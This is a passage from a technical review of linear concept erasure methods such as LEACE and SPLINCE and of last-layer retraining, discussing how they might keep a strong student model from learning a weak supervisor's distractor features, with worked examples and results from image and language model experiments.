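He and colleagues offer task-conditional LEACE as an alternative when nobody can make such pairs. It removes the attribute's difference of averages within each task class instead of over all the data. On the chest X-rays, it recovered most of the task performance that linear classifiers had lost with ordinary LEACE, and within each diagnosis it leaked about as much information about the chest tubes as ordinary LEACE did.

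The method needs task labels, and He and colleagues used true ones. In the two-feature example, weak labels would be good enough. Sorting inputs by the weak label and erasing D within each class leaves C + 0.13D, which is far closer to C than the C − 0.6D left by ordinary LEACE. This works because a weak label that contradicts D can only have come from C. If the supervisor also got a random tenth of its labels wrong, the result would be C − 0.35D, still better than ordinary LEACE. Nobody seems to have tried this with a real weak supervisor.

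### Earlier erasers and the oracle version

The simplest linear eraser deletes the direction of the difference of averages, δ, by projecting every example onto the space perpendicular to it. This also achieves linear guardedness, but it uses δ both to measure the concept and to remove it, whereas LEACE measures the concept with the best linear predictor. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that the two edits coincide when the data have an average of zero and uncorrelated components with a variance of 1. Activations rarely meet these conditions, so plain deletion usually changes them more than necessary. In the two-feature example, both edits leave only C − 0.6D, but deletion causes a mean squared change of 1.53, compared with 1.36 for LEACE.

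Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends this kind of deletion to concepts with more than two values. Belrose and colleagues show that SAL also guarantees linear guardedness if it removes enough directions, which its inventors had not proved.

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the direction that classifier uses, and repeats until no new classifier succeeds. In the two-feature example, the first round deletes D and leaves C. But C still predicts D 80% of the time, so the second round deletes C too, and the student has nothing left to learn from. Stopping after one round would have been ideal here, but INLP's stopping rule requires a second.

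The damage is easy to see in larger models. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from BERT, an early language model from Google. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, while LEACE removed 17. Even after INLP, a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

An even smaller edit is possible if Z is known for every example, including those the model sees after training. EleutherAI calls this oracle LEACE. It predicts X from Z by least squares and subtracts the prediction, then restores the overall average:

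X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z])

where Σ_ZZ is the covariance of Z. For a concept with two equally common values, this shifts each class by half the difference of averages so that the two averages meet. In the two-feature example, oracle LEACE and ordinary LEACE give the same result, because the student's representation contains D exactly.

Oracle LEACE is a poor choice for preparing a student's training data, even when the distractor is as easy to measure as length. Its edit depends on Z, so it can leave traces of Z that a nonlinear network can detect. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often predicted Z better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE computes its edit from X alone, so it can't add information about Z, and EleutherAI recommends it whenever a deep network will train on the result.

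### The original experiments

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on short biographies, each labeled with the person's gender and profession. They erased gender from BERT's representation of each biography, after which linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance. RLACE, a rival method that searches for the edit by gradient descent, came close to the same result but was about 100 times slower.

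They then looked at how well a classifier predicted professions. To measure bias, they compared how often it recognised men and women who really did belong to a profession:

| | Accuracy on professions | Typical gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

The last row is the most relevant to a student trained after the edit. Refitting the classifier on the edited representation brought back nearly two thirds of the gap that erasure had closed. The theorem of He and colleagues may explain why. LEACE makes the average representations of men and women equal across all biographies, but the gap is measured within professions, where gender can still be predictable from the representation. Training on the true labels in this experiment favored using any gender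 information that helped predict them. Training on labels from a supervisor that relied on gender would presumably favor it more strongly.

In a second experiment, Belrose and colleagues tested how much BERT depends on part-of-speech information. They erased this information from one layer at a time and measured how well BERT still filled in missing words. Erasing it with LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. With INLP, the effect was largest at layer 6, but INLP deletes so many dimensions that its effect is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information.

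### Erasing a concept at every layer

Erasing a concept from one layer may not be enough, because later layers can make it linearly readable again. Belrose and colleagues therefore proposed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. Editing one layer changes what later layers receive, so edits fitted to the original model's activations might no longer work. Concept scrubbing therefore has to fit the edits in order from the first layer to the last, each on activations produced with the earlier edits applied.

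"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" erases part-of-speech information from Meta's LLaMA models and EleutherAI's Pythia models, using labels from an automatic tagger. The edits were fitted on about 4 million tokens and tested on about 4 million more. The table shows the error in predicting text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Random erasure removes the same number of directions, chosen at random, and the last column is a baseline that uses only how common each token is.

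| Model | Unedited | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that SAL damages more of the surrounding information than LEACE does. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first needs some caution for the Pythia models, because three of the four did worse after LEACE than the baseline that ignores context. Losing only part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than that baseline, so scrubbing probably disrupted other things too.

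Part of speech is also an unusually broad concept. A distractor such as text length or image background should be less entangled with everything else the model does. Belrose and colleagues asked for tests on narrower concepts. They also suggested scrubbing a model while it trains, but warned that it might learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

### Later work on LEACE

Erasure seems to help most when the concept is prominent. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applies LEACE to document embeddings, which are vectors used to compare texts, to make the comparison depend less on a text's language or source. In summaries of Swiss court cases, the main direction of variation separated German texts from French ones, and after LEACE the two clusters merged. Across the datasets tested, LEACE helped more when the main direction accounted for more of the total variation. This is encouraging for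 distractor suppression, because a student is likely to pick up a feature that dominates the representation.

*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) removes the need to know Z. Its method groups the embeddings into clusters and gives LEACE the cluster numbers in place of concept labels. Using this method before weak training would risk erasing the intended concept, because the clusters might correspond to it.

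In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) try to reduce the damage to the task. They measure how much erasing one concept interferes with another by the relative drop in how well a linear classifier or regression can recover the second concept. In the two-feature example, regression explains all the variance of C before D is erased and 64% afterward, so the interference is 0.36. Pont and Garth transform the representation to separate the distractor from the task before running an existing eraser. Compared with running the eraser alone, this raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points and left about as much of the erased concept readable. However, measuring interference with the task requires task labels, and with weak labels the result would partly reflect interference with the supervisor's mistakes.

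### Erasure before training on weak labels

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that erases a distractor from a student's representation and then trains the student on a weaker supervisor's labels. EleutherAI, which led the work on LEACE, did not try erasure in its weak-to-strong experiments. Wen and colleagues describe five methods from their automated search in detail, and none of them erases a concept. Liu and colleagues studied weak labels and distractors together, but their remedy was to retrain the student on the examples where it was most confident.

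The closest experiment used true labels. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, 2026) built a version of Waterbirds, a standard test in which a model must tell land birds from water birds. In their 2,066 training images, every land bird was on a land background and every water bird on a water background. With no minority examples to learn from, the labels fitted the background exactly as well as the bird.

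Fel and colleagues found the background's direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. This is the r = 0 case, and it needed no bird labels. The student was DINOv2, a pretrained image model. When they froze its layers and trained only a classifier on top, LEACE and other erasers brought worst-group accuracy close to the level from training on balanced data.

The results were less favourable when the whole network could adapt. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Fel and colleagues compared the erasers with their own penalties, which discourage the classifier from using the background but don't require its removal from the representation. Applied at the last layer, the penalties raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%. Even so, with the most accurate penalties, as with the erasers, even a nonlinear classifier could no longer detect the background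 from the representation. At a middle layer, the penalties reached between 86% and 94% and did better than LEACE, because the network had re-encoded the background in a nonlinear form that LEACE doesn't remove.

A supervisor that judged birds only by their backgrounds would have produced the same labels on these training images. In that narrow sense, the frozen-model result shows that erasure can elicit the right concept from labels that fit the distractor perfectly. But all of these labels were correct. In a normal collection, some water birds would be on land, and the supervisor would call them land birds. The student would then have to learn to recognise birds despite these wrong labels. The two-feature calculation suggests that a linear student could do this, but no experiment has confirmed it.

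*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) combined a missing feature with imperfect labels. It used a model that relied on a spurious feature to label a large set of unlabelled examples. A second model, without access to the feature, was then trained on those labels and a smaller set of true labels. The aim was to make the second model as accurate as the first.

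That success would be a concern for weak-to-strong training. If the remaining features can together substitute for the missing one, a student with enough data can learn to reproduce the labeller's predictions, including those that relied on the distractor. The two-feature student can't do this because its only features are C and D, and LEACE removes D completely. But a large pretrained model has thousands of features, and LEACE guarantees only that no linear combination of them predicts the distractor on the data used for the fit.

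A direct test would need little more than what Fel and colleagues built. A small image model trained on photographs with the usual correlation could label new images that include minority examples, and DINOv2 could then learn from those labels with and without LEACE. Comparing an eraser fitted on paired images with one fitted on the training set would also show whether erasure reduces performance on majority examples as much as the calculation suggests.

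## Where concept erasure fails

LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers can't predict the distractor on the data used for the fit. Some students can still use the distractor, and erasure sometimes removes what the student needs to learn. The experiments on these problems used true labels or only measured how much of a concept survived erasure, so the consequences for weak labels have to be calculated, mostly with the two-feature example.

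### Nonlinear students

After LEACE, the two-feature student's only input is C − 0.6D. This number is 0.4 or −1.6 when D is +1, and −0.4 or 1.6 when D is −1. A small neural network can distinguish the four values and so recover both C and D exactly. If it is trained on the weak labels, it outputs D on every input and scores 80%, as the student did without erasure. The linear student scored 100% only because it couldn't separate the four values.

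Erasure leaves similar traces in real representations. He and colleagues tested it on CelebA with four pretrained image models. They measured how well classifiers could recover the erased attribute by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the image model, and small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90. The linear classifiers did slightly better than guessing because LEACE estimates its edit from a finite sample.

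Erasers designed to stop nonlinear classifiers have also left some of the concept recoverable. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) applied earlier erasers, then tried to recover gender from biographies and dialect from tweets. Even with the best of these erasers, nonlinear classifiers beat the majority-class guess by 12 to 14 percentage points on fine-tuned BERT and by 8 to 12 points on frozen BERT.

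These figures show what a student could recover, which may be more than it would use. Hermann and colleagues found that networks favour features that are easy to extract, so making a distractor harder to extract could reduce its salience even if the information remains. This wouldn't adequately protect private data, but it might be enough when the student can extract the intended concept more easily than the distractor.

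### Later layers and fine-tuning

How fully later layers rebuild an erased concept depends partly on which layer the engineer edits. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, then trained linear classifiers to find it in later layers. Compared with the unedited model, the classifiers' accuracy fell by only 6 to 13 points when the edit was to any of the first seven layers, and by 17 to 46 points when it was to an upper layer.

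Masking the words, so that BERT had to infer each one from its context, reversed the pattern. After removal from the second layer, accuracy in later layers was only 33% to 42%, compared with about 32% for guessing the most common tag. Recovery therefore depends on whether the input still contains the evidence, and it usually does for a distractor such as text length or image background.

INLP is also imprecise for this kind of test. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that LEACE removes information more precisely. LEACE deletes far fewer directions, so later layers would probably have more information left from which to rebuild the erased concept.

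Erasure can also fail during fine-tuning. The LEACE edit is a fixed matrix, computed before training from the covariance between the activations and the distractor. If training changes the layers before the edit, this covariance changes too, and the edit no longer cancels it.

Experiments with other kinds of erasure show how networks can recover a concept in training:

- *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes pruning concepts related to North America from DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. After retraining, the broader concept returned weakly, and it had become less prominent in layer 6 and more prominent in layer 5.
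- *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that an erased concept can re-emerge after fine-tuning on unrelated data. The weights moved consistently along the line of the change that erasure had made, which random drift would not explain.
- *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) covers six image generators from which researchers had erased Van Gogh's style. After 100 steps of training on images in that style, five of the six produced it again in most of their pictures.

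The image generators are a harsher test than weak labels would be, because the researchers deliberately restored the erased style. Weak labels that follow a distractor would also train a student to recover the erased feature, though less directly.

A linear classifier on a frozen representation avoids both of these routes, because no earlier layer can change and no later layer can combine features nonlinearly. If LEACE is the last step before the classifier and the training data resemble the data LEACE was fitted on, the classifier's score has no covariance with the distractor, whatever labels it learns from. LEACE is therefore safest to use with weak labels when the student is frozen.

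Concept erasure can also fail when the downstream classifier has more than two classes. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) gives an example with points in the four quadrants of a plane, arranged so that no linear classifier can predict the concept. A four-class classifier can still learn which quadrant each point is in, and the quadrant reveals the concept.

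Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the classifier's answers can't reveal a two-valued concept if no linear yes-or-no rule can predict that concept from the representation. LEACE doesn't ensure that no such rule exists, because it only equalises averages. In the two-feature example, the sign of C − 0.6D matches D on 80% of inputs. This does no harm here, because the right answer also matches D on 80% of inputs.

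### Complete erasure and its cost

When nonlinear models can still recover an erased concept, the obvious response is to erase it nonlinearly. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder produces the erased representation, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the original from that representation and the concept's value. The training objective penalises both reconstruction error and any statistical dependence between the erased representation and the concept.

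On BERT representations of biographies, this reduced gender recovery to about chance while keeping 74% accuracy on professions. At the same level of erasure, Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, kept 56% accuracy, or 61% when it could use the true professions.

Simai and colleagues prove that their eraser would be ideal if it met both objectives perfectly, but they assume that everything worth keeping is independent of the erased concept. A distractor breaks this assumption by definition, because it correlates with the intended concept. In their simulation, small departures from independence did little harm, but correlations in training data can be much stronger.

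In the two-feature example, a deterministic edit that hides D completely can preserve only whether C and D agree. They agree 80% of the time for either value of D, so knowing whether they agree doesn't help predict D. It doesn't help predict C either, so the student is left guessing. LEACE helped the linear student because it left D recoverable by other means. Complete erasure is therefore the wrong goal when the data used for the fit contain the correlation that makes D a distractor.

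Richer representations allow more of a compromise between hiding a concept and keeping task accuracy, but the two goals still conflict. Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly dialect correlated with sentiment in a set of tweets, up to the point where 80% of happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of sad tweets were in the other. The stronger the correlation, the more sentiment accuracy they had to give up to hide the dialect. With *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), another method of this kind, the concept became steadily harder to recover as the eraser kept fewer dimensions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

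When Akbari and colleagues applied Obliviator to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using the true profession labels, erasing gender completely reduced accuracy only slightly. They conclude that some of the overlap between gender and profession comes from how a particular model represents them, rather than from the world. A strong student may therefore be easier to edit than BERT was, although this result depended on true task labels.

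### Protecting the intended concept with SPLINCE

LEACE ignores the task, so it can remove part of the intended concept along with the distractor. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a linear eraser that uses the task label to limit this damage. Their method, SPLINCE, also spelled SPLICE, finds the smallest edit P that meets two conditions:

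PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

SPLINCE requires the edited representation to have no covariance with the distractor Z, as LEACE does, and also to keep its covariance with the task label Y exactly as it was. It therefore removes the same directions as LEACE but moves the examples differently in doing so.

This can help a model whose last layer stays fixed. Holsteg and colleagues measured how strongly gender stereotypes about professions, and factual cues such as the word "waitress", affected whether Llama models continued a sentence with "he" or "she". The figures for Llama 2 7B show how much the odds of "he" over "she" multiply when each score rises by one unit:

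| | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| After LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| After SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

Both methods removed most of the stereotype's effect, but LEACE weakened the factual cue while SPLINCE strengthened it. The SPLINCE result shows that the model's behaviour can change even when a covariance is kept fixed.

SPLINCE loses its advantage over LEACE if a new linear classifier is trained after erasure without regularization. Holsteg and colleagues prove that the classifier then makes the same predictions with either method. Both methods remove the same directions, so their outputs differ only by an invertible linear map, which the classifier can offset by adjusting its weights. When He and colleagues retrained linear classifiers after each method, AUROC differed by at most 0.009. A student with a frozen representation normally has its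 last layer trained after erasure, so SPLINCE would often add nothing.

Regularization can restore a difference between erasure methods, because a penalty on large weights makes a classifier rely more on features with a large magnitude. In tests with regularized classifiers and true labels, SPLINCE gave higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE when the task and the distractor were strongly correlated.

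With only weak labels, SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes. Suppose the supervisor copies C with probability q and D otherwise. The covariance with its labels is then

Σ_XY = qΣ_XC + (1 − q)Σ_XD

The edit has to remove Σ_XD but leave this whole sum unchanged. It can do so only if

PΣ_XC = Σ_XC + ((1 − q) / q) × Σ_XD

SPLINCE therefore spreads the signal about C along the directions that used to carry D. The multiplier on the last term is 1.5 when q is 0.4, but it rises to 19 when q is 0.05, and the edit then distorts the representation badly. At q = 0, the label and the distractor are the same, so no edit can meet both conditions.

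Linear classifiers still cannot recover D. But if the supervisor also relies on a second, unidentified distractor, SPLINCE preserves the features that predict that distractor. With regularization, this could make the supervisor easier to imitate.

An engineer could instead estimate the covariance with the true label from a small trusted sample, but could also train the classifier directly on that sample. If someone can make pairs where only the distractor varies, fitting LEACE on them is still better.

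### Distractors that remain within each class

As the two-feature example showed, after LEACE a linear classifier can still detect the distractor among inputs from a single task class. The overall covariance between a feature and the distractor is the sum of the average covariance within the classes and the covariance due to differences between them. LEACE sets only this sum to zero. In that example, C − 0.6D has a covariance with D of −0.384 within each value of C, and the difference between the two values of C adds 0.384. The edit overcorrects, so among inputs with the same right answer, the student's score is lower when D is +1.

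He and colleagues measured this effect in their example of collapsed lungs and chest tubes, using 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. They fitted the erasers on one set of patients, trained classifiers to find tubes using a second set, and tested the classifiers on a third. The table gives AUROC for RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on chest X-rays. The classifiers in the "same diagnosis" rows also received the true diagnosis.

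| What the classifier detects | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, linear only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, the representation still contained a good deal of information about tubes within each diagnosis. A check over the whole population would have missed this, because the AUROC for predicting tubes was 0.804, lower than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. The CelebA results were similar, with a within-class AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 after LEACE and 91% to 97% of the original within-class leakage remaining.

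The overcorrection also appeared in the diagnoses. After LEACE, the linear classifier's AUROC for separating collapsed lungs with a tube from healthy lungs without one fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808.

He and colleagues also tested a method that regresses the representation on the attribute and subtracts the result, essentially as oracle LEACE does. Within each diagnosis, neural networks then detected the tubes more easily than they had from the unedited representation, by 0.066 to 0.142 across the three image models.

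For a linear student trained on weak labels, this leakage may matter less than it seems. Suppose the supervisor copies C with probability q and D otherwise, regardless of the input. The part of its labels copied from D is uncorrelated with every feature in the erased representation, so least squares gives the student q times the weights it would have learned from true labels. In the two-feature example, the student gives the same answers as it would if trained on true labels. The answers also match for larger representations, as long as both values of C and of D are equally common. The student still has any bias that true labels would have produced, but the supervisor's errors don't add to it.

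A real supervisor's reliance on the distractor probably depends on other features of the input. For example, a rater may read short answers carefully but judge technical ones by their length. Even a linear student may then be able to learn some of that reliance after erasure. A nonlinear student can learn it whether or not the reliance varies with other features.

Task-conditional LEACE addresses the linear part of the problem by removing the distractor within each class. It does slightly worse than LEACE on this measure in the table, probably because there was too little data. Each fit had only about 100 images showing a tube without a collapsed lung, and the representation had 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted and tested the erasers on the same images, linear classifiers scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnoses after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional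 version.

Weak labels could make this shortage much worse. The hospital's collection has 170 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. A supervisor that labeled every image with a tube as a collapsed lung would put all 170 in the wrong class. The "healthy" class would then contain no images with tubes, so the method could not estimate the effect of tubes there.

### The supervisor's own judgement

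A linear student learns nothing if the erased concept Z is the weak label itself. An engineer who sees a student imitating its supervisor might try this, because the weak labels record the supervisor's judgement for every training example. But the student is trained on those same labels, and LEACE would give every feature zero covariance with them, so no linear classifier could do better than a constant guess. In the two-feature example, the student would be right half the time and its PGR would be (0.50 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about −3.2. A nonlinear student might still recover the weak labels, but it would recover their errors as well.

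The same problem appears gradually as a distractor becomes more like the label. After LEACE removes D, the covariance left to learn from is 0.64q. To have a 99% chance of learning the right sign, a linear student needs about 50 examples when q is 0.4, but about 3,400 when q is 0.05 and D matches the label on 99% of inputs.

Erasing only the supervisor's errors sounds more promising. An error is the difference between the weak label and the true one, so its covariance with the representation is

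Σ_X,error = Σ_X,weak − Σ_X,true

The engineer can compute the weak term from the training data, but needs true labels for at least a sample to compute the true term. With the true term, the engineer could calculate the best linear classifier by least squares and wouldn't need weak labels. LEACE needs only the direction of the difference between the two terms, but knowing even that would leave just one number in the true term unknown. Li and Cai's two worlds have identical inputs and weak labels but different true labels, so the training data can't supply this information.

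Erasing the errors wouldn't work very well. In the two-feature example, errors occur only where C and D differ, and their covariance with the features points along D − C. LEACE removes that direction and leaves C + D, which is zero on every minority input. The student has to guess on those inputs and scores 90%, compared with 100% when LEACE removes only D, the feature that causes the errors.

This makes it important to separate the supervisor's judgement from the cues behind it. An engineer can erase length or background because those features can vary while the right answer stays the same. A stated opinion can vary in the same way. In Burns and colleagues' experiment with the weak label in the prompt, an eraser fitted on those prompts would have removed the label. But the opinion was only text, so each question could have been shown once with "correct" and once with "incorrect". Those pairs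 would have separated the opinion from the answer, and LEACE could have used them.

A strong student may also represent its supervisor's likely judgement, even when the prompt doesn't state it. Editing the prompt can't change that judgement without changing the question. The judgement can be distinguished from the truth only on examples where the supervisor is known to be wrong, such as common misconceptions with established answers. An eraser fitted on these examples might also work on questions that nobody can check, but only if the student represents the supervisor's mistakes in the same way on both.

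## Reweighting the last layer

The student in the two-feature example has exact copies of C and D, and its only mistake is how it weights them. Last-layer retraining keeps the representation fixed, including D, and refits the weights on examples where D doesn't predict the right answer.

### Deep feature reweighting

The standard way to reweight the last layer is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. DFR divides a network into a linear classifier at the end, called the head, and the layers before it, which turn an input into features.

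1. Train the whole network on all the training data in the usual way.
2. Discard the head and freeze the rest.
3. Take labelled examples that the network did not train on. Keep all of the smallest group and sample the same number from every other group.
4. Fit a new head to these examples by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last two steps ten times with different samples and averaged the heads. They used true labels throughout.

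| Dataset | Task | Distractor | Worst-group accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9%, 92.9% | 98.1%, 94.2% |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 46.9%, 88.3% | 95.3%, 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Words such as "never" | 65.9%, 74.7% | 82.8%, 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6%, 70.1% | 92.1%, 87.2% |

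The penalty matters because the balanced set was small. On Waterbirds, it had about 500 images for training a head on 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy there was 87.7%.

The method works because ordinary training teaches a network features that its predictions don't fully use. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images in which the type of bird always matched the background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images but 94% when the same birds were shown against plain grey, almost as good as a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network had learned to recognise the birds but relied on the background when there was one.

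In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) reproduced the Waterbirds result and also tried the method on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions. Accuracy on cancers without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. However, accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, so the lowest accuracy in any group rose by only 13 points.

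### Why a new head helps

Later studies traced most of the improvement to the balanced data. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, had found that a new head could help even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data, which they called a "free lunch".

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using the four datasets in the table. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages while keeping the amount of data constant. They gave the ordinary network the held-out examples too, so that the comparison was fair. Retraining the head helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They attribute most of the free lunch to poorly balanced baselines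 and, on Waterbirds, to a held-out set more balanced than the training data.

DFR is therefore best understood as a cheap way to use a small balanced set with true labels. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried using that set without the first stage:

| Use of the balanced set | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| New head on a pretrained network | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Fine-tuning all of a pretrained network | 89.3% | 84.4% |
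| DFR, after training on the full dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Using the full datasets added about 4 points over fine-tuning on the balanced set alone. They contain about 4,800 true labels for Waterbirds and 163,000 for CelebA. In weak-to-strong training, weak labels would have to replace these true labels and would probably add less.

### Outweighed and missing features

A new head can correct a student that represents the intended concept but gives it too little weight, though no head can recover a concept the student doesn't represent. For example, a two-feature student that represented only D would have a worst-group accuracy of zero whatever weight it gave D.

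Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network can lack the concepts a new head needs. When they trained a network on Waterbirds without pretraining, a new head reached only 53.9% accuracy on the worst group, probably because 4,800 images are too few to learn what birds look like. On CelebA, which is much larger, a network without pretraining reached 85.0%.

Another example used images with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. The label depended on the vehicle, but the digit matched the label in every training image. A new last layer trained on this network's features identified the vehicle only slightly better than one trained on features from a digit-only network, which gave 61.4% accuracy. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, the network learned the vehicle features well. The same problem could arise with weak labels, because a supervisor that judged only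 by the digit would produce labels that always matched it.

Being able to read a concept from a network doesn't show that training taught it the concept. A new head could tell coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy using features from the network trained only to tell 0s from 1s. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear classifier can read almost any smooth property from a rich enough set of features, even random ones. In their simulation, about 100 units were enough to recover two hidden variables almost perfectly from an untrained network. Yet those variables explained only about a fifth of the variation in the features of wide untrained networks.

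Last-layer retraining depends on whether the head can decode the concept from the features, regardless of how the concept came to be encoded there. But a concept that accounts for little of the variation in the features needs large weights, and the penalty that makes it possible to retrain on a small balanced set discourages large weights. Recovering such a concept would probably take more trusted labels.

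Some features also mix the concept with the distractor. In the skin-lesion experiment, the new head gave zero weight to 96% of the features. Le and colleagues visualised some of the rest and found features that responded to the lesion unless the image also contained a patch, in which case they responded to the patch. A linear head can only change the weight of such a feature, so it can't keep the response to the lesion and discard the response to the patch. This evidence comes from only a few features, and Le and colleagues caution that the visualisations may be inaccurate.

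A network may also represent the concept in an earlier layer and lose it before the last one. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) tested this in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* by training the new head on features selected from all layers. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. On HAM10000, another skin-lesion dataset, it rose from 67.3% to 69.7%, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the selected features came from late layers, so losing the concept before the last layer doesn't seem to be a major problem on these datasets.

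### A new head on weak labels

Balancing the groups isn't enough if the labels are weak. Suppose an engineer balances the groups in the two-feature example perfectly but keeps the supervisor's labels. C and D are now uncorrelated, and the labels have a correlation of 0.4 with C and 0.6 with D. Least squares therefore gives the new head a weight of 0.4 on C and 0.6 on D, the same as before.

Balancing the groups this way also requires the true value of C. Without it, the engineer would have to group examples by D and the weak label. In the two-feature example, these groups work better than the true ones. The head gives C a weight of 0.88 and D a weight of 0.12, and the student is right every time, for the same reason that task-conditional LEACE worked with these labels.

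Real supervisors also make unrelated mistakes, which are concentrated in the small groups where the label contradicts D. If the supervisor also got a random tenth of its labels wrong, about half the labels in those groups would be wrong. With unlimited data, the head would still favour C, but with only a few hundred examples it might not.

Liu and colleagues ran the closest real experiment. They froze pretrained image models (the students) and trained only the heads on labels from a weaker model (the supervisor). When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, the students beat it on all four datasets if their own data was equally unbalanced. Balancing the students' data reduced this advantage, and since the supervisor stayed the same, the students had become worse. With true labels, balancing the data improves the model.

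For their remedy of retraining on the student's most confident examples, they used the loss

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability that the student gives to the weak label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual cross-entropy loss, this puts less pressure on the student to accept labels it confidently rejects. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. Worst-group accuracy rose by 21% on Waterbirds and by 4% and 8% on two other datasets, measured relative to ordinary weak training.

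However, when the supervisor was biased and the student's data was balanced, the confident examples included fewer from the minority groups. The remedy seems to work in that setting partly by undoing the balance, so its success there is little evidence that a balanced set can suppress a distractor when the labels are weak.

### EleutherAI's probe experiments

In its experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B, EleutherAI also trained probes on the weak labels. The researchers fitted the probes to activations from layer 16 of the student's 32 layers, before any fine-tuning. One kind of probe used logistic regression, like a new head. The other gave each example the average label of its 50 nearest neighbours. They used the probes in three ways:

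- **Prediction:** the probe answered the test questions itself.
- **Relabelling:** the student trained on the probe's answers instead of the supervisor's labels.
- **Filtering:** the student trained on the supervisor's labels after the researchers had removed the 10% that disagreed most with the probe.

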